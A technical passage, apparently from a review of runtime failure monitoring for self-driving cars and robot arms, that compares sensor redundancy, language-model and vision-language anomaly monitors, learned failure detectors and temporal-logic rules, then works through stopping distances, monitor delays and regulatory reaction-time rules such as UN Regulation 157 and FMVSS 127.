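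Critics reply that human drivers use vision with a human brain, so their success is little evidence that current neural networks can do the same. Cameras need light, and software has to infer distance from their images, whereas lidar and radar measure it. Removing the radar prevents disagreements with the camera, but if the camera was wrong, the car still has the error and no longer has the disagreement as a warning.

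How much a second sensor reduces a camera's missed detections depends on how often both miss the same object at the same time. Two sensors that each miss one object in 100 could together miss anywhere from one in 100, when their misses fully overlap, to almost none, when they rarely overlap. The likely overlap depends on why the camera missed the object.

| Cause of the camera's miss | Second camera, same network | Lidar detector, same categories | Lidar clustering | Radar |
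|---|---|---|---|---|
| No category for the object | Same error likely | Same error likely | Independent | Mostly independent, but weak on foam |
| Darkness | Same error likely | Mostly independent | Mostly independent | Independent |
| Dense fog | Same error likely | Some overlap | Some overlap | Mostly independent |
| Dirt on one lens | Mostly independent | Independent | Independent | Independent |

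Cameras can provide a partly independent check on missing categories. Stereo vision and occupancy networks can detect that something fills the lane without classifying it, so a camera-only car might detect a mattress in daylight even if its object detector fails. But these methods use the same images, so darkness, glare and fog can make all of them fail at once. Lidar or radar is therefore most useful in poor visibility. The car also has to compare separate outputs, because feeding all the sensors into one network can create a new shared error. This may have happened in the DriveOSS scenes where adding camera images made results slightly worse.

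A fleet with all three sensors could measure the overlap by counting how often the lidar or radar detected an object that the camera missed, separately for day, night, rain and fog. Objects that every sensor missed are difficult to count because they leave no disagreement in the logs. To find them, developers would have to place known objects on a test road or have people review recordings from drives where the car hit something.

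## Experiments on risky scenes

A scene can be dangerous because of how its objects relate to each other, even when a perception system recognises all of them. For example, a detector may correctly label a lorry and the traffic lights it is carrying to a building site, but a planner that follows traffic lights may then stop on a motorway for lights that aren't in use. A detector may also recognise both a person and the manhole they are standing beside. People often stand beside closed manholes, but if the cover is off, the person could fall in or step into the road to get round the hole.

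Comparing sensors doesn't help here, because the lidar also detects the lorry and its load. Checking the network's confidence doesn't help either, because the network is confident and correct.

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, define a semantic anomaly as an unusual combination of familiar things, as distinct from a semantic shift, where the object itself is new. Their examples of anomalies are Tesla cars that disengaged Autopilot behind lorries carrying unlit traffic lights and braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. Flooded roads and stopped school buses, which come up in crash and defect investigations, also require a car to understand the situation as well as the objects.

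### Language models that read a list of objects

The training text of a large language model covers lorries, billboards and building sites, so the model may be able to identify a traffic light on a lorry as cargo. Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor on this idea. Twice a second, a detector called OWL-ViT compared the camera image with a vocabulary of objects and descriptions such as "near the road". Software put the matches into a prompt for text-davinci-003, a language model OpenAI released in 2022, with instructions to reason step by step about whether anything in the scene could cause an error or unsafe behaviour.

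The team tested the monitor on 69 drives in the CARLA simulator. Twenty were ordinary encounters with stop signs and traffic lights. The others each included a stop sign on a billboard, a lorry carrying a traffic light, or a strange object such as an elephant in the next lane. Without a monitor, these scenes made the simulated car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of a junction.

For comparison, the team ran two ordinary OOD detectors: the Mahalanobis distance and SCOD, which estimates how uncertain the object detector is.

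| Monitor | Billboard stop signs caught | Lights on lorries caught | Strange objects caught | Ordinary observations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| Language model, correct object list | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |

Most of the language model's errors came from mistakes in the object list. OWL-ViT sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard, perhaps because of the simulator's lighting. When the list was correct, the language model caught every anomaly. But if the list leaves out the manhole, it describes only a person standing in a street, and no language model can infer the danger from that.

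The monitor's false alarm rate is far too high for a car. At ordinary traffic lights, it flagged 46% of observations, or almost one a second. Even with a correct list, it flagged 15%, or about one every three seconds.

The scoring also favours monitors that raise many alarms. An anomaly counted as caught if the monitor raised any alarm while it was in view, so a random alarm could count as a success. On the drives without anomalies, the language model flagged about 32% of observations, while the team had set the other two detectors to flag 5%. Random alarms probably don't explain most of the result, though. On the drives with anomalies, the Mahalanobis monitor flagged 37% of ordinary observations, three times the language model's rate, and still caught only 48% of the anomalies.

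The ranking reversed in a further test, which measured how well the monitors detected the object detector's mistakes on ordinary drives. The thresholds of the two OOD detectors were loosened to allow more false alarms. SCOD caught 80% of the mistakes and the language model 9%, although both flagged over 40% of the correct outputs. A language model that is given a list of objects has no way to check whether the list is correct, so it can supplement an error monitor but not replace one.

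Elhafsi and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls. They added a distracting object that either resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head, or looked like neither. The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the harmless objects, while an autoencoder flagged 51% and 24%. The language model was much worse at predicting whether the arm would fail. Even without a distractor, the arm failed in about 30% of runs, often by reaching repeatedly for an empty part of the table, and the model could not have predicted those failures from a description of the scene.

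### A fast check and a slow one

Delay isn't a problem when sampling a simulator twice a second, because the simulator can wait for the language model to reply. A moving machine can't wait, so *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) splits the monitor into a fast check that looks for anything unusual and a slow language model that then decides whether it matters.

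The fast check uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from an input and that tend to be similar for inputs with similar meanings. Before deployment, developers store an embedding *e_i* for each observation from normal operation. During operation, the monitor computes the embedding *e_t* of the current observation and finds the stored one that points in the most similar direction:

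s = −max_i (e_i · e_t) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e_t‖)

If a scene's closest match has a similarity of 0.82, its score is −0.82. Developers set the threshold by scoring each stored observation against all the others, excluding itself because it would match perfectly. If 95% of the stored observations have a match of at least 0.90, a threshold of −0.90 accepts them, and the scene scoring −0.82 is above the threshold and raises an alarm.

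This check ran 20 times a second on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a robot. Sinha and colleagues report that it was 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 in the cloud, which implies that GPT-4 took about 18 seconds to respond. They also report that the fast check detected anomalies better than GPT-4 did, even with an embedding model of only 120 million parameters. This is probably because the fast check has a record of what is normal for this robot, while GPT-4 would have to infer it from a prompt.

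An alarm from the fast check starts the slow one. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes the scene. A language model then chooses between carrying on and one of several prepared responses. For example, a delivery drone approaching a landing pad covered in burning debris might land in a nearby field instead.

From the moment of the alarm, the planner chooses only movements that leave every prepared response possible for the next *K* time steps, which keeps the drone safe while it waits for the language model's answer. Developers assume, based on a field test of the network connection, that the answer will arrive within that time. The drone can continue towards the pad, but not so far or so fast that it could no longer reach the field. If the language model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the drone carries on and has lost little time.

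The team tested the system on written scenarios, on simulated and real drones, and on CARLA recreations of failures that self-driving cars have had on real roads. The approach depends on two conditions that are easier to meet with a drone than with a car. The vehicle must have a safe state to retreat to, and a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway is not safe. The reply must also arrive within the assumed time limit, which is hard to guarantee over a mobile network.

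The monitor catches a dangerous scene only if both checks flag it, so if each independently catches 90% of dangerous scenes, together they catch 81%. Requiring both checks also reduces false alarms, which is the attraction of the design, but this benefit depends on the fast check being selective. At 20 checks a second, a threshold that flags 5% of normal observations would trigger the slow model about once a second on average. If each reply took several seconds, the drone would spend most of its flight in the cautious state.

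### Vision-language models that read the image

A vision-language model that receives the image directly does not have to rely on an object list, which may omit objects. However, it is harder to tell what the model's answers depend on. When asked whether a junction is dangerous, the model can give a sensible reply about pedestrians and turning traffic without using the image. One way to check whether it used the image is to blur or remove it and repeat the question.

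*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a benchmark that tested 12 vision-language models on questions about road scenes with clean images, corrupted images and no image at all. The models often gave plausible answers without the visual evidence, drawing on general knowledge or on hints in the question. They date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4o, so newer models may do better. The test is still useful for any model that a developer wants to use as a monitor, because a monitor that gives the same answer with the camera covered provides no protection.

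More recently, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy and delay of failure detection for robot arms in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. They had Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model from 2025, watch a simulated arm and judge after each frame whether the task was failing. They compared it with their own detector, a small network that reads the internal values of the arm's control network. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs accepted, so guessing gives 50%.

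The vision-language model reached 71% accuracy and took 2.3 seconds per step on a workstation graphics card, while the small detector reached 84% and took about a millisecond. But the small detector was trained on labelled examples of failed runs, while the vision-language model was given only a prompt. The scoring rule also put the vision-language model at a disadvantage, because a single "failure" answer marked the whole run as a failure. Under this rule, a model that wrongly flags 1% of frames, independently, would misclassify 63% of successful 100-frame runs. Requiring several "failure" answers in a row might have narrowed the accuracy gap, but it would have lengthened the delay.

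### Erratic motion and stalled progress

A robot arm can tolerate a slow monitor for some failures but not others. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes in full a system called Sentinel, which uses a separate monitor for each of two kinds of failure. The first is erratic motion, in which the arm switches between conflicting plans and may hit something. The second is a stalled task, in which the arm moves smoothly but makes no progress or puts an object in the wrong place. The experiments date from 2024.

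STAC, the monitor for erratic motion, relies on the overlap between a robot policy's consecutive plans. A policy is the network that turns camera images into movements. Many modern policies plan several steps ahead, carry out the first few, and then plan again, so each new plan covers some of the same steps as the last. If a policy plans to pass an obstacle on the left and a moment later plans to pass it on the right, the overlapping steps conflict.

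Comparing one plan with the next would cause false alarms, because a policy may have two good options and choose between them at random. STAC therefore samples many plans each time and compares their distributions. If *P_i* is the distribution of the overlapping steps in one round of planning and *Q_(i+1)* is the distribution of the same steps in the next, the score after *j* rounds is the sum of the statistical distances *D* so far:

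η = Σ_(i=0)^(j−1) D(P_i, Q_(i+1))

The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the final scores from successful runs. If new successful runs resemble those, at most about 5% of them will raise an alarm. The threshold does not guarantee that any particular share of failures will be caught.

To detect stalled progress, GPT-4o receives frames from the whole run so far, a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and answers "ok" or "failure". The table gives results for two simulated arms closing a box and for a real robot pushing a chair under a table.

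| Monitor | Box: failures caught | Box: successes accepted | Chair: failures caught | Chair: successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% | 94% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, video | 77% | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| Sentinel (both) | 100% | 87% | 100% | 90% |

The evidence for combining the detectors is stronger in simulated tests where most failures were stalls. STAC alone caught 44% of those failures, while the combined detector, Sentinel, caught 93% with 7 percentage points more false alarms. The chair experiment had only 10 failed and 10 successful runs, and catching all 10 failures is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

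Video was essential. When GPT-4o was given only a single image of the box task, it flagged every run, including the successful ones. A still picture of a half-closed box doesn't show whether the lid is moving.

GPT-4o took an average of 14.0 seconds to reply. In the chair experiment its alarms came an average of 12.9 seconds into the run, so the published alarm times probably mark when it received the last video frame, not when it answered. Agia argues that the delay matters little because a stalled robot rarely needs urgent attention. That is reasonable for an arm standing still over a table, but a car at motorway speed would travel about 400 metres in 14 seconds.

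### Predicting the result of a planned action

Sentinel detects failures as they happen. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to warn of them before the robot moves, because a scene can look normal even when the policy has already chosen an action that will knock over plates.

ReAP has two parts. A detector estimates the current risk from camera images, using DINOv2 features. It learns from recordings of successful and failed runs, with no labels for the moment when things went wrong. For every frame of a successful run, the target is 0. For frame *t* of a failed run with *T* frames, it is

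y = t / (T − 1)

so the target climbs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This is crude, since a run that fails in its last second gets rising risk labels throughout, but it needs no human annotation beyond the outcome.

The other part, the predictor, uses the current image features and the robot's planned movements to estimate what the features will be after those movements. The detector's final layer then converts the predicted features into a future risk. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the future risk crosses its threshold.

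Liu and colleagues tested whether the predictor uses the planned movements, much as DriveBench tests whether an answer depends on the image. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 60% when they retrained it with all movements set to zero, and to 67% when they swapped in movements from another run of the same task.

Another experiment compared ReAP with earlier monitors on a real robot arm running π0.5, a general-purpose policy from 2025. FIPER combines the novelty of the image with uncertainty about the action, and SAFE-MLP is a classifier that reads the policy's internal values. Run times are for an NVIDIA A800, a data-centre graphics card, and include the policy's own 67 milliseconds.

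| Monitor | Fold cloth | Stack plates | Pick cubes | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 61% | 72% | 55% | 224 ms |
| FIPER | 51% | 76% | 80% | 225 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | 69% | 89% | 68% | 67 ms |
| ReAP | 71% | 90% | 80% | 81 ms |

ReAP has the best or equal best balanced accuracy on each of the three tasks, but it never leads the next monitor by more than about two percentage points. Its more consistent advantage is that it does well on all three. In simulation, FIPER was sometimes more accurate but slower to warn. With one policy, FIPER's accuracy was 81% against ReAP's 77%, but its average alarm came 81% of the way through a failed run, which left little chance to rescue it, compared with 33% for ReAP.

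STAC did much worse here than in Agia's experiments. In the three simulated settings where Liu and colleagues could apply it, its balanced accuracy was 51% to 58%, barely above guessing. Park and colleagues also found it weak on recent general-purpose policies, where it scored 49% to 67%. Both teams were testing a rival's method, which can put it at a disadvantage. Still, their similar results suggest that inconsistent planning is a less reliable sign of failure in these policies than in the smaller, single-task ones that Sentinel was built for.

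ReAP's main limitation is that it needs recorded failures. A laboratory can let an arm drop cubes hundreds of times, but researchers can't collect crashes that way. New kinds of failure may not resemble the recorded ones, which is also a problem for KGFP, the monitor trained on a detector's past mistakes. The real robot kept moving when ReAP raised an alarm, so the experiment doesn't show how many failures an early warning would have prevented.

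### Tracking how objects move together

A robot arm can move smoothly, finish on time and still put the cup where the plate belongs. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) argue that motion monitors can't detect this kind of error and that whole-image monitors often react to harmless changes in lighting or clutter. They also argue that Sentinel's STAC component doesn't detect failures that occur only in the surroundings, and that its vision-language model is too slow for continuous control.

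Robot-WATCHDOG uses a vision-language model only at the start, to pick out the relevant objects. Tracking software then follows the centre of each object and of the gripper. The monitor represents these points as a graph whose connections record the distance and direction between each pair.

The simpler of its two scores, called TPC, compares the run with demonstrations by a person. In simplified form, it is

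S = Σ_i |d_i − μ_i| / σ_i + Σ_(i<j) |ρ_ij − r_ij|

Here *d_i* is the distance between object *i*'s path and the closest demonstrated path, and *μ_i* and *σ_i* are the usual average and spread of that distance. The full version gives recent moments more weight. For each pair of objects, the second sum compares the correlation between their movements in this run, *ρ_ij*, with the normal correlation, *r_ij*. A misplaced cup may follow an acceptable path for a cup but be in the wrong position relative to the plate.

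The tests covered four household and sorting tasks from the public BotFails dataset, plus two new ones: setting a table and sorting waste on a moving conveyor belt. TPC had an average precision of 81% on both datasets, while the best of the older methods reached 44% and 35%. A more elaborate score, based on a network trained to predict where each object will go next, came close only on the conveyor belt, where objects move constantly.

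These results support tracking objects, but they don't settle the dispute with Sentinel, because the comparison didn't include it. Rolland and colleagues also left out six of the ten BotFails tasks because cloth, liquids and similar materials don't divide into separate objects. In the remaining tasks, the monitor follows only the centre of each object, so a cup placed upside down in the right spot looks correct. Tracking errors also affect the monitor, for example when the tracker confuses two objects after one passes behind the other. An unfamiliar object that enters the scene after the start may never become part of the graph.

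### Rules over image features

The monitors above learn what is normal or use a model's judgement. Engineers in other fields often write explicit rules instead, such as "the gripper never opens before it is over the box". Temporal logic is a formal language for these rules, with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". It normally needs exact quantities, such as positions and speeds, which a camera doesn't provide.

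Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, replace those quantities with distances between images. An engineer supplies reference pictures of a condition, such as a gripper that isn't holding anything. An image network converts each picture into an embedding *z_g* and each camera frame into an embedding *z_t*. The condition holds when the frame is close enough to at least one reference:

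min_g ‖z_t − z_g‖ ≤ ε

In the paper's example, the rule is that the gripper always stays empty, and the threshold *ε* is 0.409. Over four frames, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting each from the threshold gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. An "always" rule is scored by its lowest margin, so the monitor reports a violation at the fourth frame, where the margin is negative and the gripper has grasped an object. The shrinking margin also gives some warning before the violation.

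The monitor's threshold affects how many events it misses and how many false alarms it raises. In a simulated navigation task, the threshold with the best F1 score detected 83% of the moments when the robot was at its goal, with a precision of 87%. A more cautious method, which sets the threshold to miss few true events, detected 93% of these moments but lowered precision to 79%.

On five recordings of real robot arms, the rules reached an average F1 of 81% and put the stages of the task in the right order in four. Qwen2-VL, a 2024 vision-language model that Kapoor and colleagues call state of the art, reached 39%. They used the version with two billion parameters, which is very small, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger or newer models. In the fifth recording, where the rules got the order wrong, some stages looked alike, and no threshold can separate conditions whose embeddings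 overlap.

An engineer could photograph open manholes and write a rule that the car must never pass close to a person beside one. But as with the mattress, taking the cover off a distant manhole may hardly change the embedding of the whole image. The engineer also has to think of open manholes in advance, and nobody knew that a lorry full of traffic lights was a problem until drivers followed one.

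## Calculations and tests of response time

A correct alarm prevents a collision only if the vehicle still has room to respond. The distance it needs depends mostly on its speed, and engineers can calculate that distance before they test a car.

### From the camera to a stopped car

The response to an object in the road has six parts:

1. The camera captures an image. At ten frames a second, an object that appears just after one frame waits up to 0.1 seconds for the next.
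2. The perception network and the monitor process the image, a step called inference.
3. The software may wait for the same result in several frames before acting on it.
4. The planner decides what to do.
5. The brakes build up pressure.
6. The car slows to a stop.

The car keeps its speed *v* during the first five parts. If they take *t* seconds in total and the car then brakes at a constant deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

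d = vt + v²/(2a)

A vehicle travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) needs 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. A delay of 0.5 seconds before braking adds 15 metres. That delay might consist of 0.1 seconds each for capture, inference and planning, and 0.2 seconds for the brakes. At 10 frames a second, waiting for three frames in a row instead of one adds 0.2 seconds, or 6 metres. A monitor that takes 2 seconds adds 60 metres, almost as much as the braking distance.

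The car has to recognise the object before it gets closer than the stopping distance. The table shows how large the mattress from the earlier examples (2 metres wide and 0.3 metres high) would look at that distance to a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

| Delay | Stopping distance | Size of the mattress in the image | Pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 79 m | 50 × 8 pixels | 380 |
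| 0.5 s plus three-frame confirmation | 85 m | 47 × 7 pixels | 330 |
| 0.5 s plus a 2 s monitor | 139 m | 29 × 4 pixels | 120 |

A slow monitor therefore raises its alarm later, and its task is also harder because it must recognise the object from a smaller image. At 139 metres, the mattress covers about a third as many pixels as it does at 79 metres.

If the car recognises an object only at distance *D*, too late to stop, it hits the object at

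v_impact = √(v² − 2a(D − vt))

A car that recognises the mattress at 50 metres, the limit of the STU lidar benchmark, and starts braking 0.5 seconds later can stop in time from speeds up to about 23 m/s (52 mph). From 30 m/s, it hits the mattress at 20 m/s. With the 2-second monitor, a car travelling at 30 m/s hits the mattress before it starts to brake.

The car can shorten this distance by slowing down while it waits, as the drones with the two-speed monitor moved cautiously until the slow model responded. If the car brakes gently at 3 m/s² during the 2-second wait, it needs 110 metres to stop instead of 139.

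### Waiting for several frames

Developers use frame confirmation to avoid braking for errors that last a single frame. Suppose a monitor processes ten frames a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in 1% of them, with each error independent. The table compares three rules for when to brake. The last two columns give the average distance a car at 30 m/s travels between the first frame that shows a real object and the frame that confirms it.

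| Rule | Time between false alarms | Object detected in 80% of frames | Object detected in 50% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 10 seconds | 1 m | 3 m |
| Two of the last three frames | 9 minutes | 5 m | 11 m |
| Three frames in a row | 28 hours | 11 m | 39 m |

The 6 metres calculated earlier is the least distance the car travels while waiting for three consecutive detections, and it assumes the monitor detects the object in every frame. One missed frame restarts the count, so the distance rises steeply for faint objects. These are also the distant objects, for which the car has the least distance to spare. Requiring detections in only two of three frames is much faster for such objects but allows far more false alarms.

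Real errors are correlated between frames, because a shadow that resembles an obstacle in one frame will probably resemble one in the next. Confirmation therefore removes fewer false alarms than the table indicates. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a report for truck drivers, describes complaints that automatic brakes responded to the shadows of bridges and to guardrails on bends. A bridge's shadow appears in dozens of consecutive frames as a truck approaches, so a short confirmation rule would not filter it out.

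### How long monitors take

Most published run times come from desktop or data-centre graphics cards, which use more power than a vehicle can easily supply. Of the monitors described so far, the fast check by Sinha and colleagues, which ran on a Jetson AGX Orin, comes closest to a vehicle-grade result.

| Monitor | Computer | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault identification between modules (Antonante and colleagues) | Not a vehicle computer | Under 5 ms | Under 0.2 m |
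| Embedding check (Sinha and colleagues) | Jetson AGX Orin | 50 ms between checks | 1.5 m |
| Grounding DINO features (Keser and colleagues) | NVIDIA A40 | 61 ms | 1.8 m |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (Park and colleagues) | Workstation graphics card | 2.3 s | 69 m |
| GPT-4o with video (Agia) | Remote service | 14.0 s | 420 m |

The small monitors finish well within half a second, even if a car's computer runs them several times more slowly. The large language and vision-language models are too slow for motorway speed, but they could still help judge longer-lasting conditions, such as a flooded road that another car has reported a kilometre ahead.

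These figures leave out some of the delay. The monitor may have to wait for the perception network to finish, and both compete for the same processor. Published times are also usually averages, whereas a car has to meet its deadline on nearly every frame. If a monitor averages 60 milliseconds but occasionally takes a second, those slow frames would add 30 metres to the stopping distance. They could occur in crowded scenes, which take longest to process.

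### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the main international standard on faults in vehicle electronics, calls the time limit for a response the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI). This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The time to detect the fault and the time to react to it must fit inside the interval:

t_detect + t_react < FTTI

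Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s when its camera freezes, 120 metres from a queue of stopped traffic. The car needs 64 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 56 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to avoid a collision. Allowing 0.3 seconds for planning and for brake pressure to build leaves 1.6 seconds to detect the frozen camera. A check over three frames would be fast enough, but not a monitor that takes 2 seconds.

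The interval depends on the situation as well as the component. The same frozen camera might do no harm for half a minute on an empty, straight road, but the interval would be 0.2 seconds if the queue were only 70 metres ahead. Engineers therefore have to design for the worst situation the operational design domain allows, or make the car drive more slowly when it has less time.

The definition suits a frozen camera better than an unfamiliar object. When a working camera records a mattress and a working network fails to recognise it, no component has broken, so there is no fault from which to measure the interval. A sensible alternative is to measure from the moment the mattress first becomes visible. The interval then depends on how far the sensors can see, and hills, bends and lorries can shorten that distance at any time.

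### Reaction times in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself in its lane and the driver must be ready to take over. It covers roads without pedestrians or oncoming traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, an amended version has allowed up to 130 km/h if the car can also change lanes during an automatic stop. More than 50 contracting parties apply the regulation. Some carmakers have recently paused such systems because of weak demand, high hardware costs and the narrow conditions in which they work.

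The regulation requires a minimum forward detection range for each maximum speed, assuming a deceleration of 5 m/s². Subtracting the braking distance from this range and dividing by the speed gives the time available before braking must begin.

| Maximum speed | Required detection range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s |
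| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

The half-second leaves less time than it appears to, because the regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal. Any confirmation over several frames must therefore finish before the car reaches that distance. If a car at 130 km/h first waited 2 seconds for a monitor, it would have to start examining the mattress at about 222 metres, where the mattress is 18 pixels wide and less than 3 high.

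The regulation also requires the car to stop for a blocked lane, which should include one blocked by a mattress. However, the engineers who approve the car check its declared detection range using a road user, such as another vehicle. A car could pass that check at 150 metres but not recognise a mattress until it is 60 metres away.

For a vehicle that cuts in ahead, the regulation gives an explicit reaction time. The car must avoid a collision if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision then exceeds

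v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v_rel* is the difference in speed. The first term is the gap that closes while the car brakes away that difference at 6 m/s², divided by the difference to express it as a time to collision. The second allows 0.35 seconds for the system to respond. At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds.

Two models of a competent and careful human driver help decide which other collisions the car should prevent. In the simpler model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate a risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds to reach a full deceleration of about 7.6 m/s². From 30 m/s, this driver needs about 103 metres to stop. The driver in the second model also reacts in 0.75 seconds but can anticipate a risk and brake gently before it becomes an emergency, and so avoids some collisions that the first driver cannot.

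When the system can no longer continue, it issues a request for the driver to take over. The request must escalate within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car starts an automatic stop, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the request, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². The regulation lists a load falling from a truck as an unplanned event that requires this request.

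This sequence suits perception failures poorly because the system keeps driving for those 10 seconds on the same perception output that the monitor has just rejected. The car may start its automatic stop immediately after a severe failure, but the regulation reserves that term for rare breakdowns that affect safe operation, which excludes a failure to recognise a mattress. The car can also brake in an emergency without waiting for the driver, but only after the system detects the risk of a collision.

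However, the car may slow down during the 10 seconds, which is probably the best response to an uncertain alarm. Slowing from 30 to 20 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 79 to 39 metres, so the car may still be able to stop in time if the perception system recognises an object late.

A separate clause covers errors by working components. Under this clause, a single perception malfunction without a failure "should not induce hazardous event", and the manufacturer must demonstrate how the design achieves this. The clause sets no time limit or error rate, so how strict it is depends on what evidence the approval authority accepts.

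### The US automatic braking rule

The US rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB), known as FMVSS 127, applies to new cars and light trucks, including those that people drive themselves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, issued it in May 2024. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise the main requirements:

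- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph.
- It must brake automatically before an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph, and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph.
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.

These requirements limit the reaction time indirectly. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking used above, stopping behind a stationary vehicle takes 39 metres from 45 mph and 69 metres from 62 mph. At the higher speed, detection therefore has to be reliable enough to trigger braking from nearly twice as far away.

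Carmakers object to this combination of speed and certainty, and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025. The group argues that the rule is practically impossible to meet with available technology and that compliant cars would drive erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French. The frame calculation partly supports the second argument, because a system that must decide from further away has a fainter image and less time to confirm it. But the group represents the companies that would have to pay for better sensors, and NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

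The court case is on hold while the government reconsiders the automatic emergency braking rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models in which the brakes performed poorly at high speed and in low light. The tests used cars and pedestrians, which are familiar objects, so the brakes are unlikely to perform better with unfamiliar ones.

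The two-year extension of the automatic emergency braking mandate is still a proposal, although Land Line and FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* both describe it as final. Until NHTSA adopts it, the deadlines remain September 2029 for most vehicles and September 2030 for small manufacturers, as set in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). FenderBender reports that the proposal would also add a procedure to verify that the braking system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver. The rule's collision requirements cover only vehicles and pedestrians, so a car that fails to brake for another object, such as a mattress, could still meet them.

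### Which fallbacks are fast enough

Fallbacks also differ widely in how much time they need. The next table compares them for a car at 30 m/s. Each row includes the half-second for sensing, computing and building brake pressure. The 5 seconds for the remote operator is an assumption.

| Fallback | Extra wait | Braking | Stopping distance | Size of the mattress at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
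| Automatic emergency braking | None | 7 m/s² | 79 m | 50 × 8 pixels |
| Controlled stop | None | 4 m/s² | 128 m | 31 × 5 pixels |
| Driver takes over and brakes hard | 2.7 s | 7 m/s² | 160 m | 25 × 4 pixels |
| Remote operator orders a controlled stop | 5 s | 4 m/s² | 278 m | 14 × 2 pixels |
| Driver does not respond, car stops itself | 10 s | 4 m/s² | 428 m | 9 × 1 pixels |

Only the first two rows give distances at which a camera has much chance of recognising a small object. Emergency braking needs the least room but is the most dangerous response to a false alarm. Land Line reports that NHTSA has been investigating some Freightliner trucks since 2023 after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle present, and that some stopped completely in a traffic lane. A controlled stop needs 49 metres more but gives following drivers more time to react.

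*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of 2.7 seconds between the take-over request, or the event itself, and the driver's first response. The averages in individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been using a handheld device.

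Drivers can take much longer when nothing seems urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that 26 people in a driving simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The 10 seconds that UN Regulation 157 gives drivers would be enough for most drivers in these studies but not for the slowest.

A driver who has just touched the brake or steering wheel may not yet understand the situation. A driver who looks up from a phone has to find the mattress, check the next lane and choose between braking and steering. This is probably easier in a simulator than on the road, because participants know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen.

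A driver who takes over in the average time and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs an alert at least 4.9 seconds before the car would reach the object. An alert 2 seconds before impact leaves the average driver no time to act. Such late alerts appear in investigations of Tesla crashes and the 2018 Uber crash. A monitor that warns of fog or a dirty lens can often give 10 seconds' notice, so handing control to the driver works much better for gradual problems than for sudden obstacles.

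A remote operator faces network delay and has to understand a scene from a video feed, so they are more useful for helping a stopped vehicle than for preventing a collision. Waymo uses "remote assistance" to mean giving the car information or advice, not steering it.

### The Santa Monica collision

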